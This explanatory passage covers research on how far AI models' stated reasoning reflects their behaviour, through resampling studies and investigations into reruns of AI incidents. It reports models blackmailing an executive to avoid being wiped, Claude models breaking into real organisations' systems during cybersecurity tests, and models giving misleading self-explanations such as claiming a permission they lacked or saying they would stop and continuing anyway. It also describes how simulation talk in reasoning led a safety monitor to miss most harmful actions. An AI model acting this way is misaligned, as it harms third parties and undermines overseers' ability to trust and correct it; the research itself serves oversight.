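Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, fewer than any other type of sentence. Their effect was a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome, moving the probability from 50 to 53 percent gives about 0.002. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive a threat, had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the models' statements about survival were mostly rationalisations, but acknowledge that a motive could operate inside a network without appearing in its reasoning.

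Removing the sentence also calls for caution because the emails about the wipe stay in the context, and they could trigger a disposition to avoid being wiped on their own. To test the aim itself, an overseer could change the emails so that the executive plans to wipe a different system. The scenario's designers also tried giving the assistant no explicit goal and a replacement with the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail, which is hard to explain as an attempt to complete a task. The designers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

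The way an overseer edits a model's reasoning also affects the result. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, blackmail rates hardly changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. An overseer who pasted in a warning and saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model had a fixed aim.

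### Causes that the reasoning never mentions

A model's reasoning can also leave out something that influenced it. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They picked 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

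They then copied the first sentence of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first three, and so on. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint had slightly biased many steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, appeared 30 percent less often with the hint.

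A similar thing happened when a model decided whether to interview job applicants. Only the name on each CV was changed, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models almost never mention either in such decisions, but the name affected which observations the model made about the CV. Across eight CVs, the choice of observations accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference in decisions between Black women and white men, although the relationship was statistically significant for only five of the CVs. Each stated reason could affect the decision, but someone reading the full list couldn't tell where the bias came from.

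### A false instruction and a reckless model

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. This came close to saying that the models had followed a false instruction, which is how the incidents first appear. In September, Anthropic said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

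According to the later assessment, the configuration error was the proximate cause, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened without it. But the assessment also found "biased reasoning", in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and "recklessness", a willingness to keep pursuing the task despite possible harm. To separate these from the effect of the false instruction, the investigators edited the transcripts and let the models continue from there.

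| Model | What the investigators added | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | It said they might be real in about 88% of runs instead of 11%, but still acted out of bounds in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
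| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It engaged with the company's systems in about 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | The rate fell to about 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | An operator's note prohibiting access | The rate fell to 0% |

Opus 4.7 comes closest to having misread its instructions. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it, partly because its name nearly matched the fictional target's. Information about permission therefore changed the model's behaviour, but more evidence that the company was real did not. Even so, in its reasoning the model questioned its permission in only 1.5 percent of reruns, which Anthropic considers reckless.

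The false statement about the simulation explains less of what Mythos 5 did. If the model's actions had depended on believing that statement, evidence against it should have made the model more cautious. The evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did until the investigators made it unmistakable that the statement was false. A reminder to stay within the task's scope also became less effective within a few turns. The model stopped in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but in only 40 percent when three of its own turns came in between.

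An incident involving an unreleased research model shows why an overseer shouldn't judge a disposition from one run. The model stopped attacking a company when it recognised that the company was real, which suggested that it cared about avoiding real harm. When investigators reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It stopped more readily when they gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, and gave up within four turns in every run that began from the point where its original target had shut down. The original instructions included no such command, which partly explains why the model persisted.

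Comparing models on the same transcript helps to isolate the effect of training. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to a harmful plan, it held back in about 23 percent of reruns, while the newer Opus 5 held back in all of them. Both models had the same false instruction and evidence. But Opus 5 was continuing another model's transcript, which may have affected its behaviour, and in the research model's transcript Opus 5 almost never held back.

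Anthropic also compared versions of Mythos 5. It took a copy from partway through training and gave it more exercises that reward a model for accepting legitimate obstacles. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's average score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released version, which had less of this training, scored about 4.1. This supports the view that training affected the disposition, although Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

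The investigators found no aim beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to conceal what the models had done. The behaviour came from both the instructions and the model, since the prompt supplied the goal and training had left Mythos 5 disposed to keep pursuing it when it should have stopped. Palisade suspects much the same of the models that resisted shutdown.

### How far can an overseer trust the stated reasons?

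Anthropic's investigation also measured how well the models' explanations matched other evidence about them. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each result from the incident in isolation, they judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for only about 1 percent of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but in context it usually explained it away or ignored it.

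Mythos 5's answers depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers to ordinary questions and in 27 percent when the question was described as a private note. The research model said in 225 of 300 answers that it wouldn't proceed against a real target, but in 210 of those 225 it continued anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. In 75 percent of its answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission. When the investigators asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that it had none.

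These figures come from a few unusual transcripts, so they don't measure how often self-explanations are accurate in general. The investigators also looked inside Mythos 5 with a tool that translates its internal activity into sentences. For 19 percent of the actions that the model's reasoning described as simulated, the tool's output indicated that the surroundings were real. Because such tools can produce false statements, Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it didn't express.

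Misleading reasons can also affect the software that monitors a model. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because it treated the talk of a simulation as evidence that the activity was allowed. It flagged about 50 percent when the investigators removed the reasoning and left the messages, actions and results. In an incident involving a different model, the monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model hadn't mentioned it in its reasoning. An overseer therefore has good reason to run such a monitor both with and without the reasoning.
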